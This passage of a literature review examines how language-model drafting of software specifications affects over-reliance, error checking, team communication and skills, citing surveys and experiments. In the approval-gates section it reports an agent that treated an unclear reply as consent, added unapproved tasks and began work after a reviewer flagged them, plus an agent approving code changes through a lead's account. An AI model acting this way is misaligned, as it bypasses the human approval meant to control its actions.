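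The best evidence of over-reliance is therefore a wrong output that somebody accepted. For the password feature, a researcher could add a requirement that contradicts the meeting notes, such as a reset link that never expires, and see who approves it. The reviewers would need the notes, because someone without them might approve the requirement even after checking carefully.

Reading time and people's own accounts of their checking are weaker evidence. A product owner who approves a correct draft without reading it makes no visible mistake, but the same habit will eventually let an error through. Checking a reliable tool less often can be reasonable when little depends on the result.

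### What 119 practitioners reported

In the surveys of requirements work, practitioners named over-reliance as one of the main threats. De Souza Santos, Santos and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Dependence, Overreliance, and Addiction Related Behaviors*, asked 119 people from 17 countries, most of them recruited through Prolific, about their own behaviour. Data scientists (34) and full-stack developers (26) were the largest groups, and the few requirements engineers were among 18 people with other roles. The questions covered the use of language models in software work generally, not specifications in particular.

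Three of the 18 questions on behaviour dealt with over-reliance.

| Question, in short | Answers |
|---|---|
| Would you be comfortable using model-generated code in production without human review? | Most said no. A minority said yes, and a smaller group said only for non-critical tasks. |
| How often have you put models ahead of documentation, discussions with peers or other resources? | About half said "often" or "very often". |
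| How often have you ignored coworkers or meetings and trusted models to complete your tasks? | A clear majority said they did so frequently. |

De Souza Santos and colleagues conclude that practitioners now turn to models first but still verify the output. The evidence that they verify it is weaker, because none of the 18 questions asked how often people do so. The claim rests mainly on what respondents said they would be comfortable with, and a developer who dislikes the idea of unreviewed code may still review it only briefly. The same problem affects the survey by Rani and colleagues, in which most users said that a person reviews the AI's suggestions.

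The other two answers don't show over-reliance in the strict sense either. Asking a model before a colleague does harm only if the model's answer is worse. When respondents described a day without these tools, 45 expected to work more slowly or with more effort, and 35 expected little or no effect. Those answers are consistent with fairly mild dependence. But de Souza Santos and colleagues classed 19 responses as signs of over-reliance, including one from a person who would wait until the model came back.

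The high frequencies may also be unreliable. More than half of the respondents chose "often" or "very often" for most of the ten questions about addiction-like behaviour, yet hardly anyone described a loss of control in their own words. The researchers give more weight to the written answers. Many respondents may have picked high values whatever the question was, which would inflate the answers about colleagues and documentation too.

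### Why a fluent specification is hard to check

When code is wrong, it often crashes or fails a test, and somebody looks into it. Before their experiment, Dissanayake and colleagues interviewed 12 regular users of generative AI, one of whom didn't go through much of an agent's work "unless it is not working". A specification doesn't run, so the password story can be wrong for months without a crash or failed test to reveal it, until somebody builds the feature and customers try to use it.

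Missing content is harder to notice than wrong content. A reader can question the 30-minute limit because it's on the page, but nothing there prompts them to ask about the dead mailboxes. Research on automation makes a similar distinction, summarised in *Trusting the Tool* (2026), between errors of commission, where people follow incorrect advice, and errors of omission, where they miss problems that the tool didn't flag. Approving the guessed limit would be an error of commission, and never asking about the dead mailboxes would be an error of omission. Both can come from automation bias, which the *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes as a tendency to rely too much on automated output and discount information that contradicts it.

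Many readers also lack the source material. A developer who wasn't in the meeting can judge whether the password story is clear, but can't tell which details the shop decided on and which the model guessed. Even readers who have the sources may not use them. Checking a draft against Helfrich and Regino's interviews for the habit-tracking app would mean reviewing more than four hours of conversation, which is likely to discourage people. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes an experiment in which 2,784 people labelling data with an AI's help were less likely to correct its mistakes when doing so took extra effort.

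Practitioners seem to adjust their trust in AI to how hard its output is to check, at least in principle. In *Defining AI Roles in Requirements Elicitation and Analysis*, Li and Ren (2026) interviewed six practitioners and collected 67 survey responses, and found that trust was higher when the output was easy to verify and the decision mattered less. But a specification can look easier to verify than it is. Anyone can see within a minute that every user story has a role, an action and a benefit, and it's tempting to count that as a review.

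Good prose makes this worse. Ibrahim and colleagues point out that models present invented content as fluently, and often as confidently, as facts, so people can mistake polish for reliability. A human analyst who is unsure often writes a vague sentence, which an experienced reader learns to ask about. A model's guess about the link's lifetime, however, is probably one of the most precise sentences in its draft.

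### Experiments with known errors

The ideal experiment would give people a model-written specification containing planted errors, along with its source material, and count how many errors they found. Each existing experiment has only some of these features. Mircea and colleagues had people judge model-written user stories, but nobody knew in advance where the errors were. Broccia and colleagues used requirements with known errors, but people had written them. Dissanayake and colleagues planted errors in an agent's code rather than in a specification.

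The last of these is the most informative about checking. Thirty-six people aged 19 to 35 each did six short Python tasks with a coding agent. In two tasks the agent's solution was correct, in two it failed an automatic check, and in two it contained an error that the check didn't detect. Participants were warned in the instructions that the check covered only basic functions. They could reread the task description, run their own examples and question the agent for as long as they liked.

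Of the 71 tasks that had a hidden error and usable results, participants fixed the error in 28. In 34 of the other 43, they rated their confidence in the solution at 4 or 5 out of 5. Confidence was almost the same whether they had fixed the error (4.30 in the first half of the session) or not (4.12). Relying on a product owner who says the specification looks fine would therefore be a mistake.

Participants' ratings of how thoroughly they had checked were more useful, averaging 4.14 for tasks in which they fixed the hidden error and 3.49 for the others. Of the 16 people who fixed one hidden error and not the other, ten said they had been more thorough on the one they fixed, and only one said the opposite. In a review meeting, asking people how they checked the work is probably better than asking whether they are sure of it.

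More skilled programmers also fixed more of the hidden errors. Beginners fixed 17%, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced programmers 57%, though these percentages are rough because there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers. Experience with AI agents made no measurable difference, and people who often delegated work to agents were neither more nor less thorough than the rest. This illustrates why frequent use shouldn't count as evidence of over-reliance.

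Participants spent 10.8 minutes on the tasks in which they fixed the hidden error and 5.8 minutes on the others. Some of the extra time presumably went into the repair, so five more minutes of reading might not have helped everyone. Broccia and colleagues found that students who took longer to inspect requirements did slightly worse.

Seeing a failure may make people more careful, but only briefly. Participants fixed 12 of 24 hidden errors when the task came straight after one with a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when a correct solution came in between. The evidence is weak, because the second group had only six people and participants overall did no better after a visible failure than before it.

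The share of hidden errors that participants fixed also rose, from 28% to 51%, after they learned halfway through the session how their first three solutions had done. Practice may explain part of the rise, since everyone got the feedback and there was no comparison group. People who write specifications rarely get such prompt feedback. The calls from locked-out customers come months later and go to the support desk, so the person who approved the story may never hear of them.

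### How far these results apply to specifications

The 61% isn't an estimate for specifications. The programmers' job was easier than a product owner's in one respect, because the task description contained everything they needed to find the error. But they had less reason to care, since nobody was going to use the code.

Expertise and a stake in the result could make a large difference to how carefully people check. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counts nine studies that found automation bias and four that didn't. Many of those that found it used online workers who had no stake in the task. The evidence was much weaker or absent when experts did something close to their real job. An experienced product owner who will have to explain a failed release may well read a model's output more carefully than a volunteer in a laboratory.

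The experiment by Broccia and colleagues is closer in subject matter. Their students did slightly worse with ChatGPT's help, although the ranges of uncertainty overlapped. Each document had about 40 requirements, and about half of them contained a known defect. The nine types of defect included vague pronouns, passive voice and contradictory numbers. None of the types covered missing requirements, or requirements that were clear and consistent but not what the customer wanted. The experiment therefore shows that a model's help can fail to improve how well people check the form of requirements, but it did not test how well they check the content.

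Research on knowledge workers in general is less directly relevant. Lee and colleagues' 2025 work on critical thinking is often cited, including by Ibrahim and colleagues for the idea that people fall back on a model's answer when a task demands more thought than they can spare. But it is a survey in which people described their own thinking, so it can't show how many errors they missed.

The missing experiment wouldn't be hard to run. Researchers could have a current model draft specifications from a few sets of meeting notes, then plant an invented limit, a contradiction and an omission in each draft. Giving the notes to only half of the reviewers would show how much the notes help them find these errors.

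### Which remedies have been shown to catch errors?

| Remedy | Evidence | Shown to catch errors? |
|---|---|---|
| Making up one's mind before seeing the model's answer | Experiments on decisions made with AI advice | Yes, but not in specifications |
| Reading for one kind of defect at a time | Earlier research on requirements inspections | Yes, before model-written drafts |
| People writing the acceptance criteria | Practitioners' opinions | No |
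| The 40 EPIC practices | Practitioners' opinions and a correlation | No |
| Approval gates | Logs from the designers' own projects | No |
| A model as reviewer | Its own findings and experts' ratings | Partly, because nobody counted how many findings were real |

### Deciding before reading

Cognitive forcing means arranging a task so that people have to think before they can accept a machine's answer, for example by writing down their own decision first. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos published the best-known experiments on it in 2021, and *Trusting the Tool* summarises the result as a reduction in over-reliance. Most other remedies on the list lack evidence that they lead people to accept fewer errors. But the experiments tested decisions such as choosing one option over another with an AI recommendation, while a specification contains dozens of decisions at once.

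A product owner could still use the idea. Before opening the model's draft of the password feature, they could spend five minutes listing who will use the feature, what could go wrong for those users and which limits the shop has agreed on. If the list includes customers who have changed jobs, comparing it with the draft will reveal that the draft leaves them out. A product owner who reads the draft first will probably think mainly about the cases it lists. Nobody has measured how well this works for specifications, and it takes up some of the time that the model saved.

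Explanations are a less reliable remedy. According to *Trusting the Tool*, they can increase over-reliance, and they reduce it when they make checking the answer easier than doing the task alone. For requirements, this suggests asking the model for sources instead of reasons. An engineer can check "Customers should reset by email, according to the notes" in a few seconds. If the model guessed a thirty-minute limit that nobody chose, a plausible reason such as "Thirty minutes balances security and convenience" could make the guess more convincing.

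Giving reviewers a narrower task also seems to help. *A Gated Spec-Driven Workflow* (Abdo and Brom, 2026) cites earlier research on requirements inspections, in which people found more faults when they followed scenarios aimed at specific kinds of defect than when they used a general checklist or read as they liked. For the password feature, one colleague could trace every number to its source while another could look only for customers who couldn't use the feature. Scenario-based reading is one of the few remedies tested on requirements documents, and it needs no new tools. But model-written drafts contain different mistakes from human ones, so the scenarios would have to target invented details and missing cases more than clumsy wording.

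### Acceptance criteria and the 40 EPIC practices

Many teams have someone approve the acceptance criteria even if that person reads little else, and partial reading was common among the practitioners Agarwal and colleagues interviewed. Approving criteria is very different from writing them. To write a criterion about the link's lifetime, the product owner has to choose a number or ask someone, but they can approve "expires after 30 minutes" with one click and no thought. Writing the criteria before seeing the model's version would also be a form of cognitive forcing, but no experiment here shows that it catches errors.

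The main evidence on criteria comes from interviews by Claudino and colleagues about EPIC, their framework of 40 practices for specifications, plans and task lists. They took the practices from the best-scoring documents in the open-source projects they studied, and found nothing new to add from 30 guides written by practitioners. Of the 15 practitioners they interviewed, 12 agreed that a specification should state measurable outcomes, 12 that it should describe how to check them, and 13 that it should say when the work counts as finished. One explained that agents report something like 780 passed tests, which means little to someone who doesn't know what the tests cover.

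Marking open decisions in the text may be the most useful practice for model-written drafts. In the password story, "expires after 30 minutes" would become "expires after [needs clarification]", which nobody can approve by accident. Nine of the 15 practitioners strongly agreed with the practice. It depends on the model marking the gap instead of filling it.

A majority of the 15 endorsed each of the 40 practices. Their agreement is limited evidence for the practices, because few people would argue against consistent terms or clear limits, and the researchers recruited through their own network and its referrals. The objections are more informative. One practitioner doubted that anyone would read "all the things that agents created", and another said that people follow only the checks that can block the process. The correlation between good specifications and fewer bug fixes, described in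 the previous section, doesn't show that the practices catch errors.

Claudino and colleagues have also turned EPIC into instructions that a coding agent can follow to review a specification. The agent scores the document, quotes the passages each score is based on and turns open decisions into questions. The researchers show examples of its output but haven't measured its reliability.

### Approval gates

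An approval gate stops the work until a person has accepted the latest document. Abdo and Brom designed a workflow with a gate after each planning stage and then studied its logs. The workflow begins with an interview in which the agent asks one question per message and records each decision, the rejected alternatives and a sign that would justify reconsidering it. A specification, a plan and a task list follow, and the user must approve each in words.

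The logs cover nine pieces of work in seven projects from September and October 2026, run almost entirely on Claude Opus 5. Abdo and Brom were the only users. Five of the nine were books, a research dossier or a research paper. The study had no comparison without gates, so it can't show how many errors the gates prevented, but it does show some ways approval can fail.

In one case, the agent asked whether to keep a chapter's original figures or replace them with openly licensed ones. The users gave an unclear reply about redoing some changes. The agent took this as consent and added four tasks to a list they had already approved. A second, reviewing agent reported that nobody had approved the new tasks. The first agent edited the tasks and started the work within two minutes, without asking. The users objected only after it had replaced the figures.

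Logging problems helps only if somebody has time to read the log. In the same project, an agent noted in four tasks that the text of a chapter didn't refer to two of its figures. The notes were logged, but nobody acted on the problem until the users read the chapter themselves. The logs from all nine pieces of work contain 430 notes of this kind.

How the workflow asks for approval may also matter. At the end of one project, the agent proposed eight lessons for future work one by one, and the users accepted three and refused five. At the end of another piece of work, they approved all the proposed lessons at once. The second set may have been better, but a long document with a single "approve" button makes it easy to accept everything. Asking separately about the link's lifetime, its single use and the stored address would take longer, but would make it harder to approve them without checking.

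Some approvals don't involve a person. Abdo and Brom cite a twelve-week study of a financial technology start-up that had begun requiring someone other than the author to review each change. For 71 of the next 263 changes to the main version of the code, the only approval came from an agent using the technical lead's account.

### Models as reviewers

The reviewing agent in this workflow checked each document against a fixed list of defects and against its source document. In its first reviews, it reported that 15 of 20 documents, including all four specifications, had at least one defect serious enough to stop the work. The most common defects were technical claims without proof (15 times) and acceptance criteria that depended on someone's opinion (11 times). Six times, it reported that a specification contained a decision the user had not made. The 30-minute limit belongs in this last group,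 and a reviewer can recognise it because the workflow records what the user decided.

Nobody checked how many of these defects were real or how many the reviewer missed. Only five of its 111 reports listed no defects, although its instructions described a clean report as the usual outcome. The documents may have been poor, or a model asked to look for defects may tend to report some regardless. The reviews also weren't always independent. In 39 of 81 recorded requests, the agent in charge had added its own comments, such as claims that it had already fixed earlier problems.

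Experts had a similar impression of an older tool. In *DeepQuali*, Trendowicz, Seifert and colleagues (2026) had GPT-4o, a 2024 model, rate user stories from two small German software companies on the INVEST criteria and explain its ratings. Two experts at each company compared the ratings with their own. They liked the explanations and were willing to use the tool if it became part of their normal software. But they said it sometimes reported problems that didn't exist, and some felt it was looking for problems to report. They also said nobody can judge whether a story is independent without seeing the rest of the backlog.

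People stop using tools that raise too many false alarms. Trendowicz and colleagues also found the opposite error, with the model tending to rate testability higher than the experts did. For three of the four experts, its rating matched theirs on none of the five stories. However, the experts agreed only weakly with one another, so a mismatch doesn't show who was right.

A newer model agreed with experts more closely. In *LLM-Assisted INVEST Evaluation and Improvement of User Stories* (February 2026), Hernández-Agüero, Quesada-López and Chaves-Sánchez had GPT-5.1 rate 49 real stories for a university scholarship system on a five-point scale. Depending on the criterion, the model was within one point of the experts' median rating for 94% to 100% of the stories. These figures overstate the agreement because the experts gave most stories high marks, and a tool that gave every story a 4 would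 also be within one point of every 3, 4 and 5. The model's ratings were still somewhat informative, since they ranked the stories in a moderately similar order to the experts' ratings.

GPT-5.1 then rewrote the stories, and three experts rated them again. The ratings rose significantly for four of the six INVEST criteria: negotiable, estimable, small and testable. However, experts had reviewed and validated the rewrites during the process, which may have made the later ratings more favourable, and the study had no comparison group of stories that people had improved without a model. The stories also contained no planted errors, so the result shows that experts preferred the new versions but doesn't show whether the model found what was wrong with the old ones.

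In the study by Hernández-Agüero and colleagues, the experts and the model agreed most closely on whether a story is valuable. Ratings of value didn't rise significantly after the rewrite, partly because they were already high. The password story would probably score well on value too, but the score would mean little unless somebody had asked the locked-out customers.

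## How does model drafting change communication and the division of work in teams?

Product owners who draft with a model can do more of the work alone, before developers or customers see anything. This saves them time, but some of the effort seems to move to the people who read and check the documents. A draft that looks finished can also replace a conversation that the team needed. The evidence on specifications comes mostly from interviews with the people who write them, while the best measurements of work moving to reviewers come from studies of code.

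### Eight product owners at XITASO

*Faster than the Team, Faster than the Customer* (Steghöfer, 2026) gives the most detailed account of these changes inside one company. The company, XITASO, is a German software service provider with 240 employees. Its teams typically have about seven people, including one product owner. Between April and July 2024, its internal expert groups proposed 20 uses for AI. A committee then chose to look more closely at managing the backlog and handling tenders, in which organisations invite companies to bid for a project.

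Steghöfer interviewed eight of the 17 product owners, five in the winter of 2025–26 and three in April 2026. All eight already used AI and had at least five years' experience in the role. They used the company's own chatbot, which gave access to models such as GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet, and several commercial tools.

The paper lists 15 uses, including summarising changes to a product, which three product owners wanted but none had adopted. The most common use, by seven of the eight product owners, was tidying the backlog, for example by splitting large stories, adding acceptance criteria and finding duplicates. They still set priorities and estimated effort themselves, because the tools did neither reliably.

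Some product owners reported large time savings. One said that a specialised tool had cut the time for judging a tender from four hours to 30 minutes, and another reported turning a spreadsheet into a backlog in two hours instead of eight. A complex tender can run to 600 pages or more, so anyone who judges it in half an hour depends heavily on the tool's summary. That summary is hard to check because it doesn't show where its statements come from.

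The tools worked best when they had access to the project's documents and backlog. Some customers forbade this for legal reasons, and the stories then came out too generic.

Most of the benefit went to the person using the tool. One product owner said AI had cleared up many ideas that would otherwise have come up only in a meeting with the team, but another said the number of rounds of discussion hadn't changed. Customers didn't give feedback any faster either. Steghöfer points out that a product owner who gets ahead of the customer can commit the team to the wrong requirements sooner than before.

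Poor drafts also reached other people. One product owner uploaded a generated story without checking it, and a developer reacted badly to its highly technical description. Someone else noticed a story in which users had to register every time they logged in. Anyone who has used a website would spot that mistake when reading the story, but they could read the password story carefully several times without questioning its 30-minute limit.

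A third product owner described a developer who disliked every AI-generated ticket "purely based on emotion, no rational arguments". Steghöfer interviewed no developers, so we have only the product owner's account. A developer who has already received a few unchecked drafts may have good reasons to dislike AI-generated tickets.

Steghöfer is also XITASO's head of research and innovation, and acknowledges that colleagues may have held back criticism for that reason. The participants checked the summaries of their interviews, but no second researcher coded the material. Because the two rounds involved different people, some of the apparent change between them may reflect who took part.

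### The conversation behind a user story

A user story is supposed to start a conversation. Ron Jeffries lists its three parts as card, conversation and confirmation. Steghöfer argues that current tools move part of this conversation into a private chat. The product owner explains the background to the model, answers the questions it generates and settles on a version. The team then receives the story without the exchange that produced it.

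For the password feature, the product owner might tell the model that support is getting too many calls and that a link lasting 24 hours seems too risky, but the developers would see only that the link "expires after 30 minutes".

One advantage of an unfinished card is that it gives the developer and product owner more reason to talk than a draft that looks complete. If the card specifies only that the link shouldn't last forever, the developer has to ask how long it should last. While they are talking, the product owner may mention that many of the customers are businesses, and the developer may remember losing an old work email address after a merger.

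One product owner at XITASO went further than the others and connected Claude Code, a coding agent, to the team's task board and source code. The agent could then assess whether a requirement was feasible with the current system and draft acceptance criteria that matched how the software behaved. The product owner no longer had to wait for a meeting with the developers, so the developers had less say in what requirements meant and how to meet them.

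That isn't necessarily a loss, since developers may welcome fewer interruptions and the code is often a better source than their memory of it. But a developer might know that the company plans to replace its mail system next month, which the agent can't find in the code.

Steghöfer treats the interviews as evidence that shared understanding is eroding. The interviews show that some conversations moved or disappeared, but Steghöfer didn't test whether developers understood the requirements less well afterwards. A study could test this by asking the product owner and each developer separately what should happen in a few unusual cases, then comparing how closely their answers match for stories drafted with a model and stories written together.

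In programming too, engineers report talking with their peers less often when they use AI, and the more experienced ones report larger differences between working with and without it (*Perceived Differences in Activity and Experience*, 2026). Some of the lost conversations were probably routine questions that a model answers well.

Other uses give people more to talk about. Product owners at XITASO made clickable prototypes, in some cases during a discussion with the customer, who could then react to a screen instead of an abstract description. Spec-driven teams have also reported that a shared specification helped product owners and developers understand each other. The effect on communication probably depends largely on whether people look at the draft together while it's still easy to change. If a product owner brought the model's password story to the team with the 30 minutes marked as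 a guess, the draft would start the conversation about as well as a card does.

### Cognitive debt and intent debt

Software engineers use the term technical debt for shortcuts in code that make later changes harder. Storey (2026), in *From Technical Debt to Cognitive and Intent Debt*, adds two kinds. Cognitive debt is the erosion of a team's shared understanding of its system. Intent debt is the absence or erosion of the written goals, constraints and reasons that should guide how the system evolves.

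Storey's main example is a team of students building a product quickly on an entrepreneurship course. By the eighth week, simple changes were breaking things in unexpected places. The students blamed messy code at first, but it turned out that nobody could explain why the team had made certain design decisions or how the parts of the system were supposed to fit together, and the team hadn't recorded its reasons.

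The password feature could produce either kind of debt. If nobody wrote down why the link lasts 30 minutes, the shop has intent debt. If nobody on the team can predict how a new limit would affect links customers have already received, it has cognitive debt. A team can have one without the other. For instance, everyone may remember the reason for the limit even though no document contains it, which works only until those people leave.

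A model can help with intent debt by turning a recorded discussion into a list of decisions and reasons. It can also make the debt harder to see. If the model guesses the limit and adds a plausible justification, the document gives a reason that nobody actually had. Storey similarly warns that generated documentation can create the appearance of understanding when the team has none.

Storey recommends writing down decisions when people make them, since the reasons can be difficult or impossible to recover later. Teams can also hold walkthroughs in which developers explain code they didn't write. Signs of trouble include slow progress by new colleagues, reluctance to change the system, and people losing track of who knows what.

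This is an argument with an illustration, and it doesn't measure how common either debt is. Storey also reports that some practitioners object that recording intent isn't worth the effort, and others that teams often don't need this understanding at all, just as managers have always had to trust the people who do the work. *Cognitive Debt in the GenAI Era* (2026) deals with part of the second objection by defining cognitive debt as the gap between the understanding a team has and the understanding it needs for current or future work. A team that barely understands a throwaway prototype would have little debt, but a team that has to maintain the shop's login system for ten years could have a lot.

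### Who saves the time, and who spends it?

Drafting with a model immediately saves the writer time, but readers have to work out whether the draft makes sense, usually without knowing how carefully the writer checked it. *Product Manager Practices for Delegating Work to Generative AI* quotes a Microsoft product manager who described having to do a lot of work to improve contributions that colleagues had clearly generated with a model and not revised.

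A little extra reading by colleagues can cancel out the time a model saves the writer. In the earlier example, a model saved one person 72 minutes a week on specifications. In a seven-person team, that saving disappears if the other six each spend an extra 12 minutes a week reading and asking questions. But if clearer stories save each of them five minutes, the team gains another half an hour.

Nobody seems to have measured this balance for specifications. *The Illusion of Relief* (Dasanayake, Mandić and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 44 software practitioners in nine organisations between October 2025 and January 2026 about their work with AI in general. Just over half estimated that they saved at least four hours a week. But 36% said that excessive rounds of prompting and correction required more review or control, and one respondent described a cycle of reviewing, re-prompting and evaluating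 that can take more effort than traditional development.

Dasanayake and colleagues say they can't tell whether total mental workload rose or fell. The answers also don't show how much of the checking coworkers did, because the person who prompts the model may also correct its output.

The strongest evidence of a shift comes from Chen and Stratton's *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm* (2026), which analysed 300 million work events from 718 firms, including code changes, tasks and calendar entries. The study used differences in when firms adopted AI tools to estimate the tools' effects. Coding productivity rose, but with coding agents, reviews took longer, a larger share of code changes needed revision, and reviewers left more comments. Software output therefore rose less than expected from the gain in coding productivity.

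Jellyfish, which runs an engineering analytics platform, supplied the data and checked the manuscript only for confidential information. A Stripe fellowship, a Harvard programme and Schmidt Sciences funded the study.

These results may not fully apply to specifications. Many teams require a colleague to approve each code change, so extra work for reviewers shows up in the data. Developers can skim a specification without anyone noticing. If they do, review time might hardly increase, and the problems would appear later as questions, rework or locked-out customers.

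Surveys of "workslop", AI-generated work that looks good but lacks substance, are more relevant to documents. BetterUp's *Workslop is the new busywork. And it’s costing millions* reports on a survey of 1,150 full-time US desk workers, run with the Stanford Social Media Lab in September 2025. Forty per cent had received workslop in the previous month, and each case took about two hours to resolve. BetterUp estimates the cost at $186 a month per employee, or $9 million a year for a company of 10,000 people.

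BetterUp sells coaching and a software platform that it presents as part of the solution, so it benefits when the problem looks expensive. Its figure of $9 million a year for 10,000 people works out to $75 a month each, so the $186 seems to apply only to the 40% who received workslop. One of BetterUp's researchers told AB magazine that the nearly two hours are only about 20 minutes more than recipients would have spent if the sender hadn't used AI, so people apparently spend a lot of time fixing each other's documents anyway. If the cost is proportional to the time, AI adds about $12 or $13 per employee a month.

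Recipients still lose that time. But the survey relies on people's memories and their guesses about how a colleague produced a document. It covers desk workers in general and has no separate figure for specifications, where a single bad sentence can waste far more than 20 minutes.

### Craft, seniority and region

Changes in who does what also affect how people see their jobs. For *Out of Place in My Own Work* (Russo, 2026), Russo interviewed 21 software engineers from different roles and organisations. Many engineers work faster with generative AI, but a growing number say they feel less like engineers. Russo calls this "AI-induced displacement" and describes six sides of it:

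- how engineers justify adopting a solution that the AI generated;
- changes in their professional identity;
- conflicts with their ethical and professional standards;
- interruptions to their concentration;
- changes in recognition and collaboration within teams;
- loss of meaning in the work, and doubts about staying in it long term.

The fifth is the most relevant to specifications. Colleagues who once respected an analyst for clear, well-thought-out documents may no longer be able to tell whose thinking they are reading. Twenty-one interviews can show that some engineers have such experiences and how these differ, but not how common they are.

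Another interview study, *The Psychological Costs of Artificial Intelligence Adoption in Software Engineering* (2026), contains similar accounts. One participant, who used to write code, said, "now I'm a software engineer who prompts an AI and then reads the code".

A product manager at Microsoft took pride in writing as a craft and didn't want to hand it over to AI: "If I let AI write something for me then they're no longer my words." Others in the same study were reluctant to delegate specifications because they would still have to answer for the result. However, one neurodivergent product manager said AI made them feel less overwhelmed and left more room for their strengths. People who find writing a chore may lose very little when a model does it for them.

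Srinivasa Desikan (2026), in *Cognitive Debt and AI Vampires*, argues that the engineers who benefit tend to be senior and to work in richer countries. The essay contrasts Simon Willison, an independent programmer with 25 years' experience, with a junior engineer at a large company in San Francisco. Willison can run four agents at once but is worn out by around 11 a.m. The junior engineer felt like "basically a proxy to Claude Code", passing a manager's instructions on to the agent.

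Willison and the junior engineer both find the work harder in some way, but Willison chooses his own projects and hours. The junior engineer worried that the next model might make the job unnecessary. Srinivasa Desikan sees a similar risk for offshore engineers in cities such as Bangalore, who gained their place in the industry through demand for cheap code.

The essay draws on more than four million posts and comments from Hacker News and Reddit, as well as engineers' own writing and conversations with former colleagues. But people who post about their work aren't a random sample, and Hacker News leans towards founders and senior engineers. The essay is also about coding rather than writing specifications.

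For specifications, the regional effect could harm or help offshore developers. A company that can turn a specification into code with an agent may need fewer of them. But offshore developers often work from documents written in a second language by someone in another time zone. A product owner at XITASO suggested that developers in India could benefit from asking an AI, in their own language, about a ticket. This would help most if the tool had access to the notes behind the ticket. Without them, it could explain the 30-minute limit in Hindi but would have no record of where the limit came from.

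### Analysts' and junior engineers' jobs

No study seems to count the jobs of requirements analysts or product owners before and after their companies adopted model drafting. The available evidence is about software engineers and suggests that tasks have changed faster than total employment. Chen and Stratton found that the productivity gains from AI coding tools didn't fully carry over into changes in employment.

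In *Why AI hasn't replaced software engineers, and won't*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2026) reject the idea that AI will cause mass layoffs once it reaches some level of capability. They divide knowledge work into deciding what to do, doing it and delivering the result, and argue that AI mainly compresses the middle part. Models have improved a lot since the article was published in June 2026, but Narayanan and Kapoor don't expect better models alone to overcome the limits on deciding and delivering. They accept that individual careers could be unstable even if overall demand stays healthy.

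Junior engineers may face the most difficulty. *Who Will Become the Next Senior?* (2026) draws on interviews with eight junior and six senior engineers in South Korea, where major technology companies have largely stopped open recruitment of juniors. It reports that senior engineers now do entry-level tasks with AI instead of giving them to juniors. The interviews make it plausible that this has reduced hiring, but they can't show how much of the fall is due to AI rather than other causes, such as a weaker economy.

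The same could happen with junior analysts. Drafting routine stories and tidying the backlog are natural tasks for a beginner, and product owners at XITASO now do both with a model. But they found their backlog assistant most valuable for less experienced product owners, while experienced ones often felt they could write better stories themselves. Such a tool might make a beginner useful to a company sooner. No one has quantified either effect yet.

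Job titles may also change without anyone losing a job. The product owner who connected Claude Code to the source code wondered whether product owners would in future handle the product's vision and features and leave the user stories to others. Developers or an agent might then write more of the details.

A specification doesn't fit neatly into Narayanan and Kapoor's three-part division, because writing it involves deciding as well as doing. Typing "expires after 30 minutes" takes no skill, but somebody should choose the number. If the shop lets its analyst go because a model now writes the stories, nobody has the job of calling the locked-out customers, and the model's guesses can become decisions by default.

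## What happens to engineers' skills?

No published study seems to have tested whether people who draft specifications with a model get worse at the work, or whether beginners who do so fail to learn it. In the closest experiment, researchers measured how quickly 28 students wrote user stories and how good the stories were, but not what the students learned. Research on coding and medicine gives stronger grounds for concern. The coding results suggest that people who keep doing the thinking themselves lose much less.

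### Which skills are at stake?

Four skills matter most when someone specifies a feature such as the password reset:

- asking the right questions, such as whether locked-out customers can still open their old mail;
- spotting gaps and conflicts, such as a story that leaves out customers who have changed jobs;
- writing precisely, so that "shouldn't stay live forever" becomes a number a tester can check;
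- knowing the domain, for example that the shop's business customers often merge or change their names.

When a model drafts the story, it directly replaces only the writing, but people probably practise the other three skills partly by writing. An analyst who approves a 30-minute limit that the model filled in gets less practice at noticing that nobody has chosen a limit, and at asking about it.

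Deskilling can mean that an experienced analyst gets rusty after a year of approving a language model's drafts (decay), or that a junior analyst never becomes good at the work (non-acquisition). Researchers can detect decay by testing the same people before and after they start using the model, but to detect non-acquisition they have to compare learners who had the model with learners who didn't. Companies may also find non-acquisition harder to notice, because they have no earlier performance to compare a junior analyst's work with.

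### The experiment with 28 students

Garcia, Figueiredo and colleagues reported the most direct evidence on specifications in *A Large Language Model as a Support Tool for User Story Creation* (2026). They gave 28 undergraduates from two universities short descriptions of two systems, a technical-support platform and an organic food shop. For each system, the students wrote a user story and its use cases, which describe step by step what happens when someone uses the system. The students had access to ChatGPT-4o, based on a 2024 model, for one of the two systems.

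The researchers used a Latin square, a design that lets everyone work under both conditions while varying the order.

| | First task: support platform | Second task: organic food shop |
|---|---|---|
| Group 1 (15 students) | Without ChatGPT | With ChatGPT |
| Group 2 (13 students) | With ChatGPT | Without ChatGPT |

If the shop was easier to describe, or everyone improved with practice, both conditions benefited about equally. But the design can't rule out carry-over, because students in the second group had already seen ChatGPT's answer to one task and could have imitated it in the next.

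With ChatGPT, the average time fell from 12 minutes to 6 and the average score rose from 7.0 to 8.8 out of 10, both statistically significant differences. Two professors gave each answer 0 points if the student had failed the task, 5 if they had partly completed it and 10 if they had fully completed it. The professors' agreement was weak (0.295 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect), so the size of the improvement in scores is uncertain.

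The paper also reports "major quality problems" in the work done with ChatGPT, which was more generic and varied less from student to student. Such work could still score higher, because a generic answer can meet every requirement of the task. The scoring had only three levels, and a student who filled in the whole template could do well without having thought much about organic food.

Garcia and colleagues warn that using models may harm students' learning and their understanding of a system's requirements, but they didn't test either. They base the warning mainly on a questionnaire, in which 12 students mentioned overdependence, 9 reduced learning and 8 a lack of critical thinking. Some students may have been repeating general worries about AI instead of describing what they had just experienced. Garcia and colleagues also conclude that students who used ChatGPT lacked creativity, yet 12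 students named creativity and new ideas as a benefit.

One result hints at the value of existing skill. Students with advanced knowledge of requirements took longer with ChatGPT than those who knew little, and the researchers think they spent the extra time adjusting its answers. But most of the 28 participants were beginners, and 16 had no software development experience, so the advanced group was probably small.

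An earlier paper by Garcia and colleagues, *Documenting User Stories*, has the same design, group sizes and results as the 2025 paper. It appears to report the same experiment, so the two shouldn't count as independent evidence. The 2025 paper quotes more of the students' comments. Several students said ChatGPT's explanations and examples helped them understand concepts, while others thought that people who only copy its answers won't learn. Both views could be right, since they describe different ways of using ChatGPT.

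### Can model-written stories help people learn?

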